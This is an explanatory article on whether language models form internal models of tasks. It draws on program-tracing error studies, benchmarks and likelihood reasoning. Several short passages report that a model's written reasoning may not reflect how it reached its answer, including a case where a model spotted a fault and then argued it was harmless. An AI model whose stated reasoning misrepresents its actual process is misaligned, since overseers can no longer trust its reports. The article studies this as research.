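# What failure modes reveal about whether a language model builds internal models of the tasks it performs

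## What is an internal model of a task, and how does tracing a program test for one?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Researchers disagree about what such a network learns. Some, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, argue that it develops internal models of the things its training text describes. Such a model is something inside the network that represents a situation and changes as the situation changes. Others, including the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, attribute the success of language models largely to approximate retrieval from a vast store of remembered text. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes the dispute and cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial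 sense.

Correct answers are weak evidence that a language model has an internal model of a task, because memory can produce them too. Mistakes are sometimes more informative, because a network that recalls the usual answer tends to go wrong in different places from one that applies a slightly wrong rule. Program tracing, which means working out step by step what a program does on a given input without running it, is a good way to look for this difference. Most published tracing studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so their error rates don't describe the strongest models of late 2026.

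### How a language model produces an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often several characters long. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the main stage of training as predicting the next token across a very large body of text. A network's prior is what this training leads it to predict before it takes account of the specific case.

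An answer comes out one token at a time. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a repeated function. If S₀ is the user's input and M is the network, each cycle computes

S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end of the sequence. Nothing but the sequence passes from one cycle to the next. (Networks do cache earlier calculations to save time, but the cache holds only what the network could recompute from the tokens.) Each cycle can also do only a limited amount of work, because the network has a fixed number of layers.

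Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, gets around that limit because the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, which later cycles take as input. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply with and without such steps. Without them, it began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit problems and failed completely on larger numbers. With them, it was nearly perfect. The words in the steps hardly mattered, since the model still did well when Zhu and colleagues removed everything except numbers and symbols.

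### What a program's state is

A program's state at a given moment of execution is the values of all its variables and the place reached in the code. In the short Python program below, `range(1, 4)` gives the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and stops before 4.

```
1  total = 0
2  for i in range(1, 4):
3      total = total + i
4  total = total - 1
5  print(total)
```

Tracing it means filling in this table.

| Step | Line just run | i | total | Next line |
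|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 (no numbers left) | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 (prints 5) | 3 | 5 | end |

*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same thing in symbols, defining a trace as a sequence of pairs ⟨s, σ⟩, where s is a statement and σ is the corresponding state, a mapping from variables to values. A handful of rules determines each row of the table from the one before. For assignment, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule σ′ = σ[x ↦ v], which means that the new state is the old one except that x now has the value v. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah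 and colleagues, 2026) puts other rules into words. Addition applies once both operands are values, and a program in the paper's small test language stops with an error if it reads a variable that has no value.

### Three requirements for an internal model

An internal model of a task, which many researchers call a "world model", is information inside the network that represents the task's current state and the rules by which it changes, and that the network uses to produce its answer. So the network must represent the state (at step 7, `total` is 6) and the rules (line 3 adds `i` to `total`, and the loop ends after 3), and use both to arrive at 5.

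A network can have some of these without the others. It might hold the right total at step 7 only because it has memorized the sum of 1, 2 and 3, and have no way to continue to step 9. It might apply each rule correctly in isolation but lose the value of `total` halfway through the loop. Or it might contain both the values and the rules but produce its answer without using them.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most careful definition of the part that concerns state. Let x be the program's text, f₁(x) the network's inner activity at some layer, and m the true values of the variables. Applied to tracing, the definition is roughly that the network contains a model of those values if there is a simple function g with g(f₁(x)) = m, at least to a good approximation. g must be simple because a complicated enough function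 could do the tracing by itself. The definition also requires that no equally simple function can get m straight from the text. The 0 on line 1 of the example fails this condition because it can be copied from the program, whereas the 6 at step 7 appears nowhere in it.

They deliberately leave the rules of change, a harder problem, for later work, and they treat whether the network uses its model as a separate condition. A network could hold a perfect model in one part of its activity while the layers that produce the answer use only another part. Researchers can test for this by changing the inner value and watching the output. Li and colleagues cite a network that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when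 they fixed it at one.

In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) reaches a similar view by a different argument. He argues that an inner state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind the behaviour. He gives the example of someone who can use a map of Toronto only to mop up milk. The map still carries plenty of information about the streets, but it doesn't function as a map for that person.

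Mitchell's definition of a world model is shorter and in some ways stricter. She means "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which capture causes and yield predictions. "Simulatable" covers both the state and the rules, since a person can start the model from one situation and see what comes next. "Compressed" has no counterpart among the three requirements. It excludes a network that stores a separate entry for every step, such as one for adding 1 to 0 and another for adding 2 to 1. Such a network would keep a state, update it and use it, but it couldn't add a pair of numbers it had no entry for. Nobody has said how much compression is enough, and it seems better to treat compression as a measure of how good a model is than as a condition for having one. Mitchell's short definition doesn't mention use, but she gives weight to evidence of it in *LLMs and World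 Models, Part 2* (2025), where she discusses a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the board position that the network had encoded, its predicted moves changed to match.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting, defines a model more formally, as a set of states, a set of actions, and a function from a state and an action to the next state. *From Tokens to States* (2026) points out that every language model already fits this definition. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Fitting the definition in this way doesn't help here, because the state at issue in tracing is that `total` is 6, and the text can grow by one token at a time without anything in the network representing that fact.

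It may be more useful to ask which questions a model can answer, as Jacob Andreas of MIT does in an essay that Mitchell summarises. His weakest case is a look-up table, which has answers only to a fixed list of questions. A map of the solar system shows how the planets are arranged. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be later, and a simulator can handle a change in the Sun's mass. For the program above, the equivalent of the simulator's question would be what it prints if `+` and `-` trade meanings. (It prints −5.)

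### What else could produce the answer

The most obvious alternative to an internal model is recall. The example program closely resembles the standard way to add 1, 2 and 3, so a network that recalled the standard version would print 6, missing line 4. Marinov and colleagues describe the same error with sorting. A model that has seen the usual sorting program many times often outputs the ordinary sorted list even when the loop bounds are slightly changed or the comparison is redefined. Recall can also give perfect results. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game.

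Plain look-up works only for stored entries, so a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. But retrieval can be approximate. Yetman imagines a translation system that indexes words by their letter pairs. Given "kitty", which it has not stored, the system finds the closest match, "kitten", and correctly answers *chaton*. He argues that such retrieval is no longer a real alternative to representation, since the system compares the new word with stored features of old ones. He seems right that the system represents something, but it still falls well short of a model of a task because it doesn't keep a state or change it by a rule.

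Heuristics are shortcuts that give the right answer in common cases without following the task's rules. Someone who knows that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 can skip from line 1 to line 4 and get the correct answer, 5. If a new line makes the loop skip a number, this shortcut gives the wrong answer. In Mitchell's best-known example, a network that sorted photographs of skin lesions had learned to associate rulers with cancer, because the malignant lesions in its training photographs were more likely to have a ruler beside them. A single shortcut like this is easy to expose, but a very large collection of them is much harder to tell from a model. In the Othello network, a group of student researchers found many small rules, each about a few squares, that together nearly always got the board right.

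An internal model can also be faulty or partial. Suppose a network tracks the state correctly but treats `range(1, 4)` as including 4. It will print 9, and it will get nearly every loop of this kind wrong by an amount that anyone who knows the faulty rule can predict. This network has an internal model, but the model is wrong. A partial model can go unnoticed for a long time. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto that has the highways right and everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map. This is also why Yetman refuses to tie representation to success, and it is one form of the old distinction between competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (what shows on a particular occasion).

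None of these is all-or-nothing, and a single network can contain several. Li and colleagues say that a network that fits their definition only approximately may be using a mixture of an internal model and heuristics, and they think many networks do. For example, the multiplication network that Zhu and colleagues trained generally carried its written intermediate results forward, as the method requires, but when one of the numbers was 0 or 1, it often ignored them and used a shortcut, such as copying the other number. Mitchell suspects that people mix abstract models and heuristics too. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of a network's behaviour on a given task an internal model accounts for, and in which cases it fails to.

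### Why program tracing suits the question

For most tasks, nobody can write down the true state. Li and colleagues acknowledge that for a review, the "world" includes the writer's feelings, and that the best available substitute is a human reader's judgement. For a program, the computer can record the state. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) uses a built-in Python facility that reports the local variables and current line at each step of execution. A researcher can compare this record with a model's written trace and find the exact statement where they begin to differ. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) makes this comparison for o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

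The rules of a programming language are also exact, and a researcher can change them. Thimmaiah and colleagues give the example of redefining `+` to mean subtraction, which makes 0 the right answer to "2+2". A system that relies on the symbol's appearance will still answer 4. Changes like this are hard to make in ordinary language because nobody can list its rules.

New programs are easy to produce, and using them makes it harder for a model to answer from memory. Hasanov and colleagues warn that models can memorise a fixed set of test questions during training, which is a weakness of the older benchmarks. Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore include programs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates code at random within the rules of a language. Half of these programs are almost 800 lines or longer, and nobody would have had a reason to write them.

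Finally, people trace programs. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, note that studies of beginners link the ability to trace a piece of code to the ability to explain it, and that experts also trace code in their heads. They also give a reason to think that tracing is central to understanding a program, which is that in one standard theory, a program's meaning is the collection of all its traces. To test whether a network holds the intermediate states of a trace, they use probes, small classifiers trained to read a quantity such as a variable's value from the network's internal activity.

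Tracing is a limited test. A correct final output is weak evidence of an internal model, as the n(n + 1)/2 shortcut shows, and one correct trace is only one of the many that make up a program's meaning. A program's state is also more clearly defined than a street scene, so a network could trace code without error and still have no useful model of traffic.

### Does a written state count as internal?

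When a model uses written reasoning, the table of states may appear in its output. Beck and colleagues describe an extreme case, Meta's Code World Model, whose training included execution traces from more than 120 million Python functions. It writes out the variables, then a line of code, then the variables again. Does a state written in the output count as part of an internal model?

One answer is no, because the definition requires information to be inside the network, and a written total is outside it. To fill in step 7 of the table, the network needs only the row for step 6 and line 3 of the program. It does not have to store anything internally from one step to the next, and a person could fill in the table just as well without knowing what the program was for.

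Levy and colleagues' argument supports the opposite answer. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard. Your memory resets every ten seconds, and before each reset you may add one word to the board. You would write down intermediate results and continue from them after the reset. It would be strange to say that you had no model of the problem because part of that model was on the board. They argue that comparing a language model's tokens to notes on paper is misleading, because notes supplement a person's memory, while the tokens are all that a language model keeps from one cycle to the next.

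There is evidence that models use what they write. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in the middle of a written multiplication, the model gave 59471 for 8493 × 7 instead of 59451. Their experiment applies to written text the test of use that Li and colleagues ask for.

However, the written steps do not necessarily show everything the model computes. Levy and colleagues describe a process that adds 10 to every intermediate number before writing it down and subtracts 10 when reading it back. Its answers are correct, but the written steps look like nonsense. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports work in which the written steps were only placeholders, yet researchers could recover the missing steps from the network's deeper layers.

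The first answer is correct under the strict wording of the definition, because a written value is not internal until the network reads it back. But the two sides disagree only about where the state is. Either way, the network has to supply the rules of Python at every row of the trace, unless the user has written them out. A trace with written reasoning therefore mainly tests whether the network applies the rules one step at a time, while a question that allows no written steps also tests whether it can keep track of the state without writing it down. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, as the multiplication model did.

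## What mistakes do language models make when they trace programs?

Most of the catalogued tracing mistakes are small. For example, a model follows the right loop but adds two numbers wrongly, or it miscounts a list. The fullest catalogue is in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, which Mohammad Abdollahi and five colleagues published in November 2025. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, so they could look for where each trace went wrong.

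The study used 427 short Python programs from two public collections. The 164 from HumanEval+ average eight lines, and the 263 harder ones from LiveCodeBench average twelve. Each program had twelve inputs: five ordinary ones, five edge cases (such as an empty string or the largest number allowed) and two invalid ones that make the program fail. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and an OpenAI model each traced every program on every input, which gave 20,496 predictions. The paper names the OpenAI model as o4-mini in its abstract and methods, GPT-4o in its accuracy results and GPT-4o mini in a later experiment. o4-mini seems most likely, because the study set out to test reasoning models.

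The models were correct 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, the collection and the type of input. They failed 921 times on edge cases and 503 times on the same number of ordinary inputs.

### Nine kinds of error

Three of the researchers independently labeled each failed trace with the statement where the written reasoning first departed from the real execution and with what had gone wrong overall. The team then grouped similar failures into nine kinds of error. The table shows the total for each kind across the four models, excluding invalid inputs.

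| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Ordinary and edge inputs, both collections | LiveCodeBench edge inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Arithmetic, counting or conversion between types | 670 | 343 |
| Indexing | Wrong slice of a list, or wrong range for a loop | 127 | 33 |
| Misreported output | Correct steps, different final answer | 116 | 17 |
| Skipped statements | Missing steps | 113 | 24 |
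| Unverified logic | A plausible conclusion without a necessary check | 99 | 51 |
| Misread input | Wrong starting values | 97 | 39 |
| Control flow | Wrong decision at an `if` or a loop condition | 89 | 46 |
| Built-in functions | Wrong result for a function that Python supplies | 55 | 6 |
| Hallucination | Invented values or an invented error message | 34 | 9 |

Computation errors make up nearly half of the 1,400 failures. Abdollahi and colleagues rank control flow second in their summary, but by their counts it is seventh.

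In one computation error, Gemini evaluated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8 while working out the terms of a sequence. It then used the 9 in the rest of the trace just as it would have used the correct value, so later terms were wrong.

Claude's mistake with `range(-11, 0, -1)`, which the researchers count as an indexing error, looks more like a mistake about Python's rules. The three numbers are a start, a stop and a step. A step of −1 makes the loop count down, but the stop, 0, is already above the start, −11, so the body of the loop never runs. Claude traced the loop through −11, −10 and so on up to −1, as if the step were 1.

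In a stranger kind of error, a misreported output, Gemini correctly traced a string-building program to its result, "aaayyyaba", but then gave its answer as "aaayyyaab". Nothing in its steps explains the swapped letters. In an example of unverified logic, Claude traced a program that finds the largest prime factor of a number and stopped at 2,639 without checking whether it is prime. Because 2,639 is 7 × 13 × 29, the program would have continued to 29.

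The boundaries between these kinds of mistake are partly a matter of choice. Hasanov and colleagues sorted the failures they found into ten types. Their two worked examples, a miscount of characters and a misreading of Python's `splitlines()`, would probably fall under computation and built-in functions, respectively, in the table above. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) has separate subtypes for loops, recursion and calls to outside libraries. Counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when their categories have similar names.

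### Why the counts need a base rate

On LiveCodeBench edge inputs, the four models made 343 computation errors and 46 control-flow errors. Programs contain many more simple statements than branches, so most errors would fall on simple statements even if the models were equally good at both. The counts alone therefore don't show that the models are worse at calculating than at following branches.

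The expected number of errors in an operation is roughly the number of times it runs multiplied by its error rate. Abdollahi and colleagues count 343 calculation errors and 46 branching errors, a ratio of about 7.5. If the programs performed 7.5 calculations for every branching decision, the two error rates would be the same. If they performed 15, the models would be twice as likely to get a decision wrong as a calculation. The paper doesn't report how often each type of operation ran, so the counts don't show which one the models are worse at. The same problem affects the paper's labels for location, which put 746 failures, about half the total, at basic statements such as assignments.

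Comparing ordinary inputs with edge inputs avoids part of the problem, because the programs are the same. On LiveCodeBench, computation errors rose from 138 on ordinary inputs to 343 on edge inputs, while control-flow errors rose only from 31 to 46. That makes sense if the extra difficulty comes mainly from large numbers and long lists, which make calculations harder but don't change the branching rules. But edge inputs can also make a loop run many more times, so the number of operations still varies.

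A better approach is to fix the number of questions of each type in advance, which lets researchers compare error rates directly. *CodeSense* (2025) gives a model the values of the variables before a statement and asks for the value afterwards, with separate questions for assignments, arithmetic, constants, true-or-false expressions and function calls. It also asks how many times a loop will run and whether the program will take a particular branch. But a model given the correct state before each statement hardly has to track state, so the single-statement questions mainly test whether it knows the rules.

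### What happens after someone corrects the arithmetic

If a trace fails only because of an arithmetic mistake, giving the model the right number should be enough to fix it. Abdollahi and colleagues tested this on 439 computation errors. For each error, they wrote and ran a short Python script for the calculation the model had got wrong. They then gave the model the result and the correct part of its trace, and asked it to work out the answer again. The number of wrong answers fell by 58%, to 181. The reduction was similar for all four models, from 55% for the OpenAI model to 63% for DeepSeek R1.

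In the repaired cases, the model could evidently apply the remaining rules once it had the right value, as one would expect if it had an internal model of the task but sometimes calculated badly. The other 181 are harder to interpret. Some models didn't use the number they received properly, and some went on to mishandle a loop or a branch, or made a new mistake. The calculation itself probably also accounts for less than the full 58%. The researchers had already found the error for the model, and some retries from the same point would presumably have succeeded without the correct value, but they report no such comparison.

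Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CodeReasoner*, studied a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. They took a random sample of 50 of its failures on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and sorted them by whether the model had gone wrong in describing the program or in carrying it out. In 47 of the 50, it had gone wrong in carrying out the program.

One of these programs replaces letters in a string for as long as the string contains an "a". The model described this correctly but then stated that the input, "biec", contains an "a". It entered the loop, which should never have run, and returned "boic". The replacement was also wrong, because the table that the model had just described changes "e" to "a", which would give "boac".

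Tang and colleagues conclude that such models understand code well but can't reliably simulate it, and they blame training data that is mostly static code with few records of execution. There is good evidence for their explanation about training data. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained small models on plain-language accounts of real executions, and accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 37.5% to 68.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 48.5% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The claim about understanding is more doubtful. Descriptions of letter-replacing loops are common enough that a model could produce one largely from memory, but it would have to work out the result for "biec". The 47 failures may mean only that predicting a result is harder to do from memory than describing a loop.

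### Scoring the whole trace

A test that scores only the final answer gives full credit however the model reached it, even by luck. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) introduces a stricter test called TraceEval, which has 1,050 programs in 14 languages. Each program contains extra commands, usually 15 to 25, that print a line giving the current place in the code and some of the current values. Commands inside a loop can print many times. The model has to predict the entire printout, which can be up to 300 lines long, and it gets an exact match only if every line is correct and in the right order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working without tools, got an exact match on 5.6% of the programs. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b got 1.4% at its medium reasoning setting, and Google's Gemma 3 27B got 0.4%.

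These figures come from programs chosen for their difficulty, not from typical ones. Gupta and colleagues discarded the programs on which gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 both scored close to zero, then kept the 75 hardest remaining in each language. Exact match also counts a trace as wrong if any line is wrong. A model that got each line right 97% of the time, independently, would reproduce a 100-line trace only about 5% of the time.

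Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably wasn't tracing nearly perfectly, because it scored only 30.8% on a second measure, which is how far the predicted and real traces agree on pairs of neighbouring lines. The hypothetical model with 97% accuracy would score above 90%. We still can't tell from this score how many separate mistakes Claude Sonnet 4.5 made, because one wrong value near the start can make every line that depends on it wrong.

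*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) measured this kind of accumulation more directly. The test uses six small Python services, such as a bank ledger and a shopping cart, that keep their state between calls. Zhang made one small change to a service, often to a single token of its code, and asked models to predict its responses to the next 40 calls. The change did not affect about three quarters of the responses, so predicting the original service's responses would have scored 75.7%, higher than any of the four models. The main score therefore counts only the responses that the change affected.

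Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 54% to 62% of these right when they could see the correct responses to recent calls. When they saw their own earlier predictions instead, they got 25% to 33%. No model predicted all 40 responses correctly in more than 1.2% of cases. Earlier mistakes seem to account for much of the drop, but some of it may come from no longer having correct responses to copy. Repeating the latest visible response to the same call scores 19.3% when the visible responses are correct and 2.2% when they are a model's own predictions.

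### Predicting what real software will do

In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) asked models to predict more than variables and outputs. They gave twelve models 435 examples from real Python libraries, each with a test that checks part of the library's code. The models had to predict whether the test would pass, what type of exception it would raise if it failed, how much memory and time it would need, and which functions and lines would use the most of each.

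Most of the models predicted a pass far too often. GPT-5.5 did best, identifying 73.5% of the failing tests. Claude Opus 4.7 identified 34.5%, and GPT-5.4 only 23.5%, although GPT-5.4 was right 96% of the time when it did predict a failure. Bogomolov and Zharov suggest that the models relied more on the natural-language meaning of the code, such as its names, than on its structure, but a prior that tests usually pass would have much the same effect.

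When predicting running time, even the most accurate model, GPT-5.4, was typically off by a factor of nearly four, and most models' estimates were far too high. Meta's Code World Model was an exception because it predicted zero milliseconds in 247 cases, with the explanation that it couldn't calculate the time precisely. Its training on execution traces didn't help much here, and it did worse on most measures than Qwen3-30B, a general model of similar size.

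Poor guesses about time and memory are weak evidence against an internal model of the program, since both depend on the computer and on details of Python that the source code doesn't show. The lists of costly functions and lines are stronger evidence, because for every model, most of the functions and lines listed never ran during the test. Models seem to have serious difficulty following control flow in a large library, even though it accounts for few of the errors that Abdollahi and colleagues found in programs of around ten lines.

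### Results for newer models

A few tracing results exist for models from the second half of 2026. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers four model families, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here*). The researchers wrote 400 cases using 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them from programming contests. Each case has one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a longer one. Without tools, the models had to predict the output of both runs. For the longer run, they also had to give the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and again just after the loop ended.

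| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

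DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted 71.0% of the long-run outputs but only 39.8% of the sets of variables after the loop, even though the two questions can be almost the same. In one case, a program loops through a string of 1,002 characters and prints the final value of `ans`, 251502. A model could get this output right with a formula and still get the other variables wrong, which may partly explain the gap. But a question about several variables also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and the researchers say that accuracy can't distinguish step-by-step simulation from the use of a formula or a familiar algorithm.

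In the newer study, programs with more branches did not consistently produce more errors. Abdollahi and colleagues had found that the programs their models failed had less branching on average. They also sorted wrong answers by kind. The newer study did not, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol still fails mostly at calculation.

The strongest models now make few mistakes on very simple programs. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) used 60 multiple-choice questions about common misunderstandings of Python, such as the belief that it always evaluates both sides of an `and`. Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models answered all 60 correctly. On 27 questions without answer choices, each got at least 25 right. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B got 50 of the 60 and 17 of the 27. The strongest models in the test evidently know Python's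 ordinary rules, at least when a question depends on only one rule, so ignorance of those rules is unlikely to explain many of their failures on longer programs. These results don't show whether the models can follow altered rules.

### Do the written steps show what happened?

Abdollahi and colleagues hypothesize that wrong outputs reflect flaws in the underlying reasoning, but they can label only the flaws that appear in the text. This makes their 116 misreported outputs hard to interpret. When Gemini wrote "aaayyyaba" but answered "aaayyyaab", it may have made a copying mistake, or the network may have arrived at its answer partly by some other route, and the text would look the same in both cases.

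In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of this mismatch. They asked 14 models whether C programs had certain faults, then had a language model sort the 1,069 faults that the models missed. In 27% of these cases, the tested model had identified the fault but argued that it was harmless. For example, one program keeps subtracting 2 from a number until it reaches 0. The number can't be negative, so if it starts odd, it jumps from 1 to a huge odd number and the loop never ends. Mistral Large 3 identified the jump but concluded that the number must eventually reach 0. It may have reasoned badly, or it may have been inclined towards "no fault" from the start and written an argument to fit.

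Training doesn't necessarily make a model's answer depend on its steps. In the second stage of training, Maimon and colleagues rewarded models only for predicting the correct output, so a model could earn the reward with steps that had little to do with its answer.

For the catalogue, the researchers read only the traces that ended in a wrong answer, so they can't say how often a model writes a wrong step and still answers correctly. Each model also traced each program only once per input, so it's unclear whether Claude's mistake about `range(-11, 0, -1)` was a one-off slip or a faulty rule that it applies to every loop of that form.

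The tool experiment is the study's best evidence that the written steps matter, because it changed the steps themselves. Correcting a number led to a correct answer in 258 of the 439 cases, so the answer probably depended on the written value. The experiment does not show how the network arrived at the wrong number.

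## When is a wrong answer evidence about what is inside the model?

A wrong answer favours one explanation over another only so far as the first explanation made that answer more likely. Philosophers call this the law of likelihood. Let P(E | H) be the probability of seeing a result E if a hypothesis H is true. Then E favours H₁ over H₂ if P(E | H₁) is greater than P(E | H₂), and the ratio of the two probabilities, called the Bayes factor, measures how strongly. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* explains "favours" as a shift in the ratio of a person's degrees of belief:

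odds after the result = odds before the result × Bayes factor

If both hypotheses make a mistake equally likely, the factor is 1 and the odds stay where they were, however strange the mistake looks.

The probabilities in the Bayes factor often come from the hypothesis itself, while the odds before the test have to come from somewhere else. As Titelbaum (2024) explains, a hypothesis may imply a result (probability 1), rule it out (probability 0), or give it some chance in between. The hypothesis that the model treats `range` as including its last number implies a definite answer for every loop. Nobody can work out how much a given wrong answer supports the hypothesis that the model "doesn't really understand loops", because that hypothesis doesn't imply definite answers.

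*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) disputes the law as an account of evidence, and notes that philosophers who discuss it often consider only hypotheses that give each possible result a definite probability. A familiar objection is that anyone who has seen the result can make up a hypothesis that guaranteed it, such as "the model was bound to answer 15", and that hypothesis will have a higher likelihood than every serious rival. Comparing likelihoods is therefore much safer when the researcher writes down the hypotheses before running the test.

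### An example with a short loop

Suppose a program adds up the numbers in `range(1, 5)`. Python stops before 5, so the right answer is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, but a model answers 15. The model may have a faulty rule that the range includes its end, and so add 5 as well. Or it may have recalled that the numbers from 1 to 5 add up to 15, because the program looks like the usual way to add them. Both explanations predict 15, so we can't tell from the answer which is right.

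Changing the program to `range(2, 5)` separates these explanations. The right answer is now 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. The faulty rule gives 14, while a model that recalls the familiar sum will still answer 15. A model that has the right rule but makes an addition error will probably give an answer close to 9, such as 8 or 10.

A hypothesis's error signature is the distribution of wrong answers it predicts. The table below gives the signatures for the three hypotheses, along with the probability of the right answer, so each column adds up to 1. The numbers are invented.

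| Answer for `range(2, 5)` | Faulty rule | Recall | Right rule with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (correct) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8 or 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Anything else | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Suppose recall seems four times as likely as the faulty rule before any test, so the odds on the faulty rule are 1 to 4. If both hypotheses give 15 a probability of 0.9 on the original program, the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. On the new program, an answer of 14 has a Bayes factor of 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, which changes the odds to 45 to 4, or about 11 to 1 in favour of the faulty rule. An answer of 15 has a Bayes factor of 0.02 / 0.80 = 1/40, which lowers the odds to 1 to 160.

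The answer of 15 on the original program is strong evidence against a slip. Suppose that a slip seemed 20 times as likely as a faulty rule at the start, and that a slip would turn 10 into 15 only one time in a hundred. If the faulty rule would give 15 with probability 0.90, the answer multiplies the odds on the faulty rule against a slip by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, taking them from 1 to 20 up to 4.5 to 1. If the model next answers 8 for `range(2, 5)`, that favours a slip by three to one, but the faulty rule is still more likely, by 1.5 to 1.

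Someone who initially thought recall was 100 times as likely as the faulty rule would still think it about twice as likely after seeing the answer 14. But they would agree that this answer favors the faulty rule by a factor of 45, and a few more programs of the same kind would change their mind. The extra programs would also distinguish between kinds of recall. For `range(2, 7)`, the right answer is 20 and the faulty rule gives 27. A model that recalls the sum of the numbers from 1 to 7 will answer 28, and one that has learned to answer 15 to short sums will answer 15 again.

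### Slips and faulty rules

A slip is an occasional mistake in applying a rule that the model usually follows, whereas a faulty rule produces the same kind of error each time. A single error rarely shows which of the two caused it. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet traced `range(-11, 0, -1)` as counting up to −1, when the loop should never have run. If that was a slip, the model should trace most similar loops correctly.

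If a faulty rule caused the error, there are at least two candidates. The model might ignore the minus sign on the step, or it might assume that a loop always moves from its start towards its stop. Both rules produce the trace that Claude wrote, but they give different answers on `range(5, 0, -1)`. A model that ignores the sign will conclude that the loop never runs, while one that always moves towards the stop will correctly list 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A faulty rule can therefore produce right answers, so a researcher who collected only wrong ones would miss evidence about which rule the model uses.

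Even a near miss can come from a faulty rule. In *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), another language model, GPT-5.2, gave each failed attempt exactly one of five labels. One of the near misses was right at every position except a borderline configuration at a corner, and the researchers treat this as confirmation of an isolated slip. But a model with a wrong rule for borderline corners would have made the same mistake. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing the model on several more such corners.

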